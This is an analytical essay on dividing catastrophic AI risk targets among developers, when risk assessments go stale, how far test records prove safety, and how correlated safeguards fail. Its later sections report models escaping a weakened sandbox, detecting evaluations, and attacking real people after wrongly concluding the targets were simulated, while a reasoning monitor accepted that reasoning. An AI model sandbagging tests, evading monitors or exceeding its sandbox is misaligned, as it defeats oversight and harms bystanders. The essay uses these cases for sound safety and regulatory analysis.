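Attaching a share to a pathway, such as biological attack or loss of control, does not work because several companies contribute to each pathway and none controls it. It works better to divide each company's share by pathway. Suppose the regulator reserves 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the 1 × 10⁻⁴ target for small developers and other sources outside the scheme, and gives each of eight large developers 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Each large developer might then have limits of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for biological and chemical attacks, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cyberattacks, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for loss of control and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for everything else.

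The developer from the earlier example, whose risk is 4 × 10⁻⁵, now exceeds its share by a factor of four however many models it sells. The scheme still has to adjust when a ninth large developer appears or two of the eight merge, but these changes should be much rarer than model releases.

Regulators also have to choose between a fixed limit for each pathway and a single limit for all of them combined. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. To simplify licensing, a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three combined then replaced them. The old limits added up to 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the total hardly changed, but an operator with little debris risk could now accept more toxic risk. For AI, separate limits seem safer at first, because under a single limit a company could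 offset a well-measured risk with an optimistic guess about a poorly understood one.

The combination works better than any single candidate, but it is still unclear whose share some risks belong to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a legal test under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose an attacker needs one piece of advice and two companies' models would both give it. If one model had been unavailable, the attacker would have used the other, so under this test neither company caused the harm and the risk counts toward neither share. If the attacker needs both models, each company is a cause and the same risk counts twice. A regulator would need a further rule to divide it.

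### What open weights do to each unit

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of the model or train it further, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies. This makes it harder to attach a share of the risk target to a model, developer, use or year, though in different ways.

| Unit | Effect of publishing the weights |
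|---|---|
| Model | Anyone can make a new version, so nobody knows how many there are |
| Task | Nobody can count what people do on their own computers |
| Training compute | A little further training can change the risk while barely changing the figure |
| Developer | The company controls the release but little that happens afterwards |
| Year | Copies keep adding risk in years when the company may have stopped work on the model |
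| Pathway | The categories still apply, but nobody can add a restriction to every copy |

For the combined unit, the best available rule is probably to count a released model's risk against its developer's share in every year that people still use the model. Suppose each open model adds a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and a company with a share of 1 × 10⁻⁵ releases one model a year. If the old models stay in use and are just as dangerous, the fifth release fills the company's share and the sixth exceeds it.

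The company could stop releasing models at that point, but it could not reduce the risk from those already in circulation. It might not know how large that risk was, because developers of open models may lack information about their downstream impact, as Bommasani and colleagues note. If the company closed, its models would remain in use and nobody would hold the share.

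## Whether a share stays valid as systems change

A developer can be within its share of a risk target in January and over it by December, even if its January assessment was correct. Suppose a company has a share of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, as in the example with eight large developers, and assessors estimate its January risk at 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the limit. That estimate depends on which systems the company had in January, how much they were used, and what the world was like at the time.

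The system boundary separates what an assessment covers from the conditions it takes as given. For an AI product, the boundary might include the model's weights, the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools the model can use and the computing time it may spend on an answer. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on drawing boundaries when a system combines parts from several companies, and no standard way to list everything the system depends on.

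Three kinds of change can make the January figure wrong:

- The system changes when its developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or lets it compute for longer.
- Exposure changes when more people use the system or leave it to do more work unsupervised.
- The world changes when attackers learn new methods or defences improve.

Changes in the world can make an assessment obsolete even if the company does nothing. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. An assessor who had assumed that such work needed a skilled team would have to redo the assessment. Defenders are also finding more flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300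 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Each disclosure lets someone fix a flaw, but the Firefox test suggests that attackers can also use the fix to find the flaw.

### How aviation reopens an assessment

Certification fixes an aeroplane's design, and any later change needs approval. The amount of new evidence required depends on how much the change affects. The table combines *Changes to Type Certificates* with the separate rule on *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, both from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

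| Change to the design | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Minor: no appreciable effect on airworthiness | Use a method acceptable to the FAA, which may approve the change before seeing the data |
| Major: any other change | Supply data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply |
| Significant: for example, one that invalidates the assumptions used for certification | Normally meet today's rules instead of older ones |
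| So extensive that almost all compliance needs investigating again | Apply for a new type certificate |

The FAA adopted this approach in 2000. It explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones. AI developers do much the same when they build a new release on an existing model.

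The part about assumptions is the most useful for AI because it doesn't depend on deciding when a model becomes a new model, but it is also the hardest to apply. The *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, calls the current definition difficult to apply consistently and reports a perception that it is used as a "wild card" to class changes as significant. The committee proposes a narrower definition, with examples that include moving from piloted to autonomous operation and reducing the minimum flight crew. It also counts a software update as a functional change even if nothing physical changes.

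Aviation has little need to reopen an assessment just because people fly more, since its shares are per flight hour. But if the FAA finds from experience that an approved design has an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and the manufacturer must then submit design changes if the agency considers them necessary.

### Which AI changes would count as modifications

By the same test, a change to an AI system should reopen the assessment if it could invalidate an assumption behind it. Further training would nearly always qualify, because nobody can work out its effects from the design. A new tool that lets the model run code or spend money would too. Extra computing time per answer can make the model more capable without changing its weights, so it resembles the committee's software update. Removing a human approval step resembles flying with a smaller crew.

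Changes to filters belong on the list too. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. That is quite possible if the old filters rejected many harmless requests, but assessors would have to check how the new ones handle dangerous requests before reusing the old risk figure.

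Small changes can also accumulate. Ten updates that each raise risk by 8 percent would multiply it by about 2.2 (1.08¹⁰), but a developer who compares each version only with the previous one might see nothing alarming. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem when developers judge new models against a moving baseline. The FAA avoids part of the problem by considering a change together with all relevant earlier ones. International regulators have also proposed measuring accumulated changes against a fixed "reference type design", although the advisory committee does not generally favour the idea. For AI, the fixed reference could be the last version that received a full assessment.

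Customers make changes that the developer may not see. A business might connect a model to its payment system and let it act without approval. The developer can see the requests that reach its servers, but it may not know what the connected tools control. In aviation, outside firms can modify an aeroplane under a supplemental type certificate. The FAA notes that if the manufacturer withholds proprietary data, such a firm may have to produce its own safety assessment for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. Few AI customers could do that, because they know so little about how the model was trained. A more practical rule would require the developer to state the tools and level of autonomy that its assessment covers, and require customers to get its agreement before using other tools or allowing more autonomy.

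That rule would not reach people who fine-tune open weights (train a published model further), because they do not need the developer's agreement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The developer's only good opportunity to assess such changes is before release, when it can test the most dangerous version someone could plausibly make, including one trained to stop refusing requests. Even a careful test would not cover training methods invented later.

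### If use grows 4.6 times in a year

AI systems also change much faster than aeroplanes. An application to change an airliner remains valid for five years, while Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 around June 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 about five months later. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index.

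Exposure is growing as well. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated in November 2026 how much work the world's AI chips could do running agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6 times, but their capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. If *n* is the number of tasks in a year and *r* is the average risk per task, the total risk is

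*R* = *n* × *r*

If *n* grows 4.6-fold in a year, *r* must fall by about 78 percent to keep *R* level. After three years at the same pace, there would be 97 times as many tasks, and each could carry only about 1 percent of the original risk per task. If risk per task did not fall at all, the company at half its share in January would reach its limit in about five and a half months and end the year at 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

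Use inside a developer can grow even faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices an outside customer would pay. Use that doubles every month grows eightfold in three months. This can't continue for long, since use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, but a few months would be enough to make an assessment of the risks from internal use out of date.

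The 78 percent figure assumes that use grows as fast as capacity and that risk grows as fast as use. The first assumption seems reasonable worldwide. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so new chips are unlikely to sit idle. But some of the extra capacity may go into longer tasks, and one company's use may grow faster or slower than the total.

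The second assumption is weaker, and how weak depends on the pathway to harm. The risk of biological attacks depends on how many people want to carry one out and can get useful help. That number need not rise because millions of programmers give their agents more work. For loss of control, the amount of unsupervised work is probably a better measure of exposure, since each task may give a misaligned system another opportunity to cause harm, but tasks differ in how dangerous they are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that at most nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Most of those would presumably be less dangerous than a frontier model with access to a developer's own systems.

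Cyberattacks provide some data, though none on catastrophes. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of US adults who experienced a cyber incident. That counts against a simple link between AI use and harm, but three months is short, and a poll of individuals could miss attacks on companies or governments.

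*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 80 attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. Attacks that AI ran autonomously or semi-autonomously rose faster, from 13 to 79, which is about a sevenfold increase when projected to the full year. These two growth rates fall on either side of 4.6. Greater interest in AI attacks may have inflated both, since the database includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

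A large fall in risk per task is at least possible for some behaviours. Pogorelec reports tests in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, a fall of 92%. However, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so the improvement over the company's best earlier result was small. Large falls would have to come every year to offset growth in use. The 78% figure is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for loss of control, and probably too pessimistic for biological misuse.

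### Expiry dates, triggers and margins

The simplest fix is to give each assessment an expiry date. The regulator then only has to check whether the date has passed, and the company has to complete a new assessment before it does. Aviation sets some maintenance intervals in a similar way. If a hidden fault arises once in 100,000 flight hours and mechanics check for it every 200 hours, it goes unnoticed for about 100 hours on average, so it is present about a thousandth of the time. An AI regulator has no comparable figure for how quickly assessments become outdated, but it could use growth in exposure as a rough guide. At a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, exposure rises by 46 percent in three months and by 114 percent in six.

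Short intervals between assessments can make each one less thorough. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once had to evaluate its models every three months and completed one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, because rushed testers may not bring out everything a model can do. A hurried assessment that misses a dangerous ability could be worse than a careful one that is a few months old.

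Reassessment on a trigger avoids some needless work, but someone has to notice the trigger. The developer knows when it changes a system and can reassess before the change takes effect. It can also count the hours of autonomous work on its servers, and a regulator could require a new assessment whenever the total rises by half. At the pace Li estimates, this would happen about every three months. Responsibility for noticing changes in the outside world is harder to assign. An outside researcher or a security agency may learn of a new attack method before the developer does, so the regulator would need a way to receive such reports and the power to order a reassessment within days, much as the FAA can issue a directive.

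Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses triggers, though with narrower coverage. It requires extra analyses between Risk Reports for a much more capable public model or a much riskier internal one. Anthropic judges whether either trigger has been met, and the 30-day deadline for internal models starts only when the company recognises the risk.

Neither trigger covers growth in the use of a model that Anthropic has already analysed, or a new method of attack. Anthropic can leave both until the next regular Risk Report. Reports can be up to six months apart, and each can have a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report could describe the company as it was seven months earlier. Exposure growing at 4.6 times a year would by then be about 2.4 times what it was at the coverage date. A pause in releases, such as the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, would not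 stop people from using existing models more.

A safety margin keeps the assessed risk below the limit so that moderate changes do not immediately cause a breach. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. It does not specify the margin's size. If the risk starts a factor of *m* below the limit and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the limit after log *m* / log *g* years.

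| Margin below the limit | Risk doubles each year | Risk grows 4.6 times a year | Risk doubles each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 12 months | 5.4 months | 1 month |
| Factor of 3 | 19 months | 8.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Factor of 10 | 40 months | 18 months | 3.3 months |

The developer has to track how fast it is using up the margin and finish a new assessment before the margin runs out. This is difficult when the danger comes from new abilities rather than more use. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability. The company later found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

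Under a sensible FAA rule, a manufacturer that cannot validate data critical to a safety analysis should make the analysis or the design more conservative, and may relax this later if experience in service supports doing so. An AI developer could likewise start with a large margin and few autonomous uses, then expand as evidence comes in. The evidence would be most useful for frequent, minor failures, since a few months without incident reveal very little about a catastrophe that might happen once in 100,000 years.

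The expiry of an assessment also needs to have a consequence. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, the regulator could order it to freeze or reduce the amount of autonomous work until a new assessment is ready. If the model's weights are open, the regulator could only stop the next release.

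## Whether the rates can be measured

The January estimate in the last example, 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, was assumed. In practice, someone would have to produce that figure, and a regulator would have to be able to check it.

Such a figure can be an observed frequency, a built-up rate or an expert judgement. An observed frequency comes from counting events, such as pump failures in a million flight hours. A built-up rate combines the measured rates of parts, as in the FAA's example of a hidden fault and a second failure. Engineers often calculate it with a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They may also use an event tree, which works forwards from one failure through the safeguards that might stop it. An expert judgement is a belief stated as a number, such as a 2 percent chance that a criminal group could write a certain kind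 of malware.

The difference between the three matters when a developer and a regulator disagree. To enforce a share, the regulator needs evidence that could show that a developer is over its limit even when the developer sincerely believes it isn't. Observed frequencies can provide this, as can built-up rates if someone has measured their inputs. Expert judgement could do so only if the experts had a known record of accuracy on similar questions, as weather forecasters do, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

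### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that each trial of a system has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95 percent upper bound is therefore

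*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

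AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, which makes frequent failures easy to measure. If a model breaks out of its test environment once in a thousand runs, 3,000 runs will probably reveal it. Catastrophic risk is much harder to measure. Demonstrating the average of 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per task from the earlier example would take 3 × 10¹⁶ tasks, or 30,000 years at a trillion tasks a year. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by attackers who adapt. Testers also cannot let an attack run its course to see whether it kills anyone.

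The historical record puts only a weak upper limit on the rate of attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high their rate could be. If 30 comparable years had passed without a catastrophic attack, the limit would be 3/30, or 10 percent per year. That is a thousand times the total risk target of 1 × 10⁻⁴ used in the earlier examples, and the limit holds only if new AI systems have not changed the rate.

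### Why software was already a problem

Aviation engineers get around the limit on testing hardware by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Two 1993 papers argued that this does not work for software.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined alternatives to impossibly long tests. Programmers can fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improving record, but the statistical models for this still need far too much testing when the target is very low. Separate teams can also write different versions of the same program. If two versions failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that versions failed together much more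 often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing also could not establish independence at the level required.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone should believe about a program after watching it run without failing. If that person initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the program then runs for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

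*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is only one half. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires about a billion failure-free hours of testing, or strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good programming practice, experience with similar products or formal proof could provide reasons that strong.

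The limit on testing still applies, but researchers have since found better ways to use the other evidence. In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby considered a complex main program with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose the main program fails on one demand in a thousand, and there is one chance in a thousand that the backup has any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most about one in a million. This argument requires justifying 99.9 percent confidence that the backup has no faults, but it doesn't require running a million tests or assuming that two faulty programs fail independently. Aviation regulators instead specify how rigorously manufacturers must develop software and do not assign it a failure rate.

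A frontier model is a poor candidate for the perfect backup. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, because developers cannot prove this about current models. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about, so it may have no constant failure rate to measure. A small, verified program that cuts a model's network connection could still serve as the backup for some hazards, but it would not help with dangerous advice that a user had already received.

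### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to calculate AI risk has a structure like a fault tree, but many of its inputs are expert judgements. For each type of attack, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The attacker has to complete a series of steps, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Experts estimate each of these chances assuming the previous step succeeded.

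Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They first estimated a baseline, the harm to expect if attackers had no useful help from AI, using incident reports, law-enforcement data and figures from security companies, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. These data are thin because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review process, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities given to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer.

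The team next estimated how much AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty and answered questions of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to complete this step of the attack? Their answers link benchmark performance to a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier tried this approach on a single factor.

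The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers. This took weeks or months for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and calculated the harm each time, producing a spread of possible results.

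In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm. An AI system that could solve every benchmark task increased it further.

### How far apart the estimates are

Both the human experts and the simulated ones assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of the probabilities of individual steps were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

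The ranges that experts give may not show how wrong their estimates could be. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured, for each human expert, the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the other experts' guesses, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8. For some experts, the width of the range was almost unrelated to how unusual the estimate was.

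The product of several uncertain factors is also more uncertain than each factor alone. Suppose each of the four factors could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine (3 to the power √4). If all four errors go in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. The FAA's tolerance of a factor of three applies to the final result.

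Errors are unlikely to be independent here. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling these links is resource-intensive, so most current risk models assume independence.

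The cyber models also leave out some attack routes, improvements in defence, and a separate treatment of rare but enormous losses. They estimate expected damage in dollars, and most of their scenarios are ordinary crime or espionage. Even a perfect estimate of ransomware losses would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

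### Checking the models against events

An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that there are no comparable records for AI risk models, because the catastrophes they are meant to anticipate have not happened and near misses are poorly recorded.

Cybercrime should be easier to measure, since attacks happen every day. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not change, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. But published damage figures vary widely between sources, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. The baseline will also become harder to observe as more attackers use AI, because few attacks without AI will remain for comparison.

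Meanwhile, modellers can vary the inputs to see whether the conclusions hold, or check parts of a model separately. Jackson and colleagues recommend both, but accept that internal consistency doesn't make a model accurate. They also consider it circular to use AI systems as simulated experts, because these systems share an architecture with the ones being assessed. A future system might also deliberately bias its estimates.

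### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a bolt, which behaves the same way on a test rig as in an aeroplane, an AI model may behave differently in tests than in use, because it can detect signs of a test and adjust its behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test, but engineers had programmed them to do it, whereas an AI model could do so without anyone intending it.

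The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends.

This could greatly weaken a clean test record. Suppose that a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 test runs, so the 3/*n* bound is 0.3 percent. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of the runs, and suspicion might have changed its behaviour, only the other 40 runs are direct evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and their bound is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. That bound applies to real use only if the 40 runs are typical of it, and they may just be the runs with the fewest clues that they were tests.

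The 96 percent figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it can tell tests from real work. Considering that it might be in a test is weaker than believing it, and the model might consider this just as often when working for customers. If so, its behaviour in tests could still be a good guide to its behaviour in use. Testers would need to measure how often the model suspects a test during real work, and how its behaviour differs when it does.

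Anthropic has measured something closer to an effect on behaviour. Its reviewing system found that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a substantive choice, in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

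A model can behave worse when it suspects that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real. A developer would have to present good behaviour to show that it was within its share, but such evidence deserves less weight when the model is suspicious.

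### Ranking risks and enforcing a limit

Defenders of quantitative models reply that rough numbers are better than words such as "significant". Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of yearly damage but identify the same countermeasure as the most helpful. Suppose one assessor puts a developer's risk at 4 × 10⁻⁶ for biological attacks and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for cyberattacks, and another's figures are ten times higher. Both would tell the developer to work on biological attacks first. But they would disagree about whether the developer is within its share of 1 × 10⁻⁵, because the first total is half that share and the second is five times as large as the share.

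Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to locate. In the ransomware study, the human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of completing each step. Better data on criminal groups would therefore be more informative than another round of guesses about those steps.

Even a ranking can be wrong if the errors differ from one risk to another. In two of the nine cyber scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts' explanation, that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers, is plausible. But Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the apparent reduction to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

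Enforcing a share is harder, because the regulator needs an upper bound on risk, and a model that covers only selected scenarios tends to give a lower bound. The broad likelihood bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use are a sensible way to express what assessors know. But if a developer's limit for biological and chemical attacks is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the estimate ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the regulator cannot tell whether the developer complies.

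A regulator could require the top of the estimated range to stay below the limit. With ninefold uncertainty, a developer with a share of 1 × 10⁻⁵ would need a central estimate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. This would favour caution, but it would also reward developers for finding experts who give low estimates and narrow ranges. In the ransomware scenario, replacing the human panel with the simulated one could reduce the estimated increase in risk more than tenfold, without any change to an AI system. A regulator could reasonably use such estimates to decide which danger to investigate first, but if it used them to stop a release, the company could seek a lower estimate from a different panel.

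## Whether the shares add up: common causes and interactions

Even if every developer had a trustworthy figure for its own risk, the regulator would still have to combine the figures, and the total risk might not equal their sum. A common cause, meaning one fault or event that makes several sources fail together, could affect the total. So could an interaction, in which one actor's conduct changes the risk that another actor's system poses. Common causes are less of a problem for adding the figures than one might expect, and more of a problem for the accuracy of each figure.

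### What correlation changes

If ten sources each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 per year, however closely the sources are linked. The links do affect the chance of at least one catastrophe.

| How the ten sources behave | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever fail in the same year | 0.01 | 1 percent |
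| They fail independently | 0.01 | 0.996 percent |
| They all fail together or not at all | 0.01 | 0.1 percent |

If catastrophes from different sources are positively correlated, the same number of them fall in fewer years, so the chance of any catastrophe in a year is still at most the sum of the shares, 1 percent.

This stops being true when several smaller accidents can add up to a catastrophe. Suppose that the target concerns damage of at least $100 billion in a year, and that each of the ten sources has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion accident. No source can reach the threshold alone, so assessing each one separately would give ten catastrophic risks of zero, which add up to zero. But the total damage reaches $100 billion if at least five sources fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ if the sources are independent, but 1 × 10⁻³ if they always fail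 together, which is ten times the total risk target of 1 × 10⁻⁴ in the earlier examples.

Insurers call this accumulation risk. A company with thousands of policies can predict its yearly losses fairly well if the claims are unrelated, but not if one event can trigger them all at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want risk modellers to develop AI scenarios for single points of failure, concentrated supply chains and failures that emerge when many AI agents interact. They report that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so a defect in one provider's model could affect a large part of the economy. They also estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

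Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks they cannot yet insure, such as losses from the failure of an upstream AI provider. A regulator cannot exclude these risks, because the harm counts toward the total whether or not it is insured.

### Two safeguards that fail together

Dependence can cause larger errors within a single developer's risk estimate, because developers who rely on several safeguards will be tempted to multiply the safeguards' failure rates. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a separate filter checks its answers, and each misses 1 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of attacks, or one in ten thousand.

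The beta-factor model is a simple correction that reliability engineers use. It divides each safeguard's failure probability *Q* into a part that it shares with the other safeguard, β*Q*, and a part of its own, (1 − β)*Q*. The probability that both fail is then approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

If a tenth of the failures are shared, β is 0.1 and the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. That is 11 times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the chance that all three fail would still be about 0.001, a thousand times the one in a million that independence implies.

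A developer would need a value for β, and there is no record of catastrophic failures to estimate it from. The FAA avoids guessing by treating any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Under the fail-safe principle, no single failure may be catastrophic. Manufacturers therefore look for anything that could defeat two protections at once, such as a local fire, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, or the same mistake in design or maintenance. They can prevent many of these failures by keeping the systems physically apart.

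The FAA's example of a hidden fault and a second failure that occurs once in a million hours shows how much common causes can matter. If only 1 percent of the second failures have a cause that also produces the hidden fault, the combined rate rises from 1 × 10⁻⁹ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

AI developers cannot isolate a model from a monitor that works by reading what the model writes. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught several incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most worrying case, because the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Under the FAA's rule, the model's restraint and that monitor would count as one safeguard. Filters that Anthropic uses on released models would have blocked the same attack,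 so a different kind of safeguard can still add protection.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Using another company's model as the monitor may not make the two models' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

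These percentages describe how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed. They are not values of β, which concerns how often the models fail together. The same study also found that a model used as a judge to check weaker models overstated their accuracy, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the models' shared rejections were correct.

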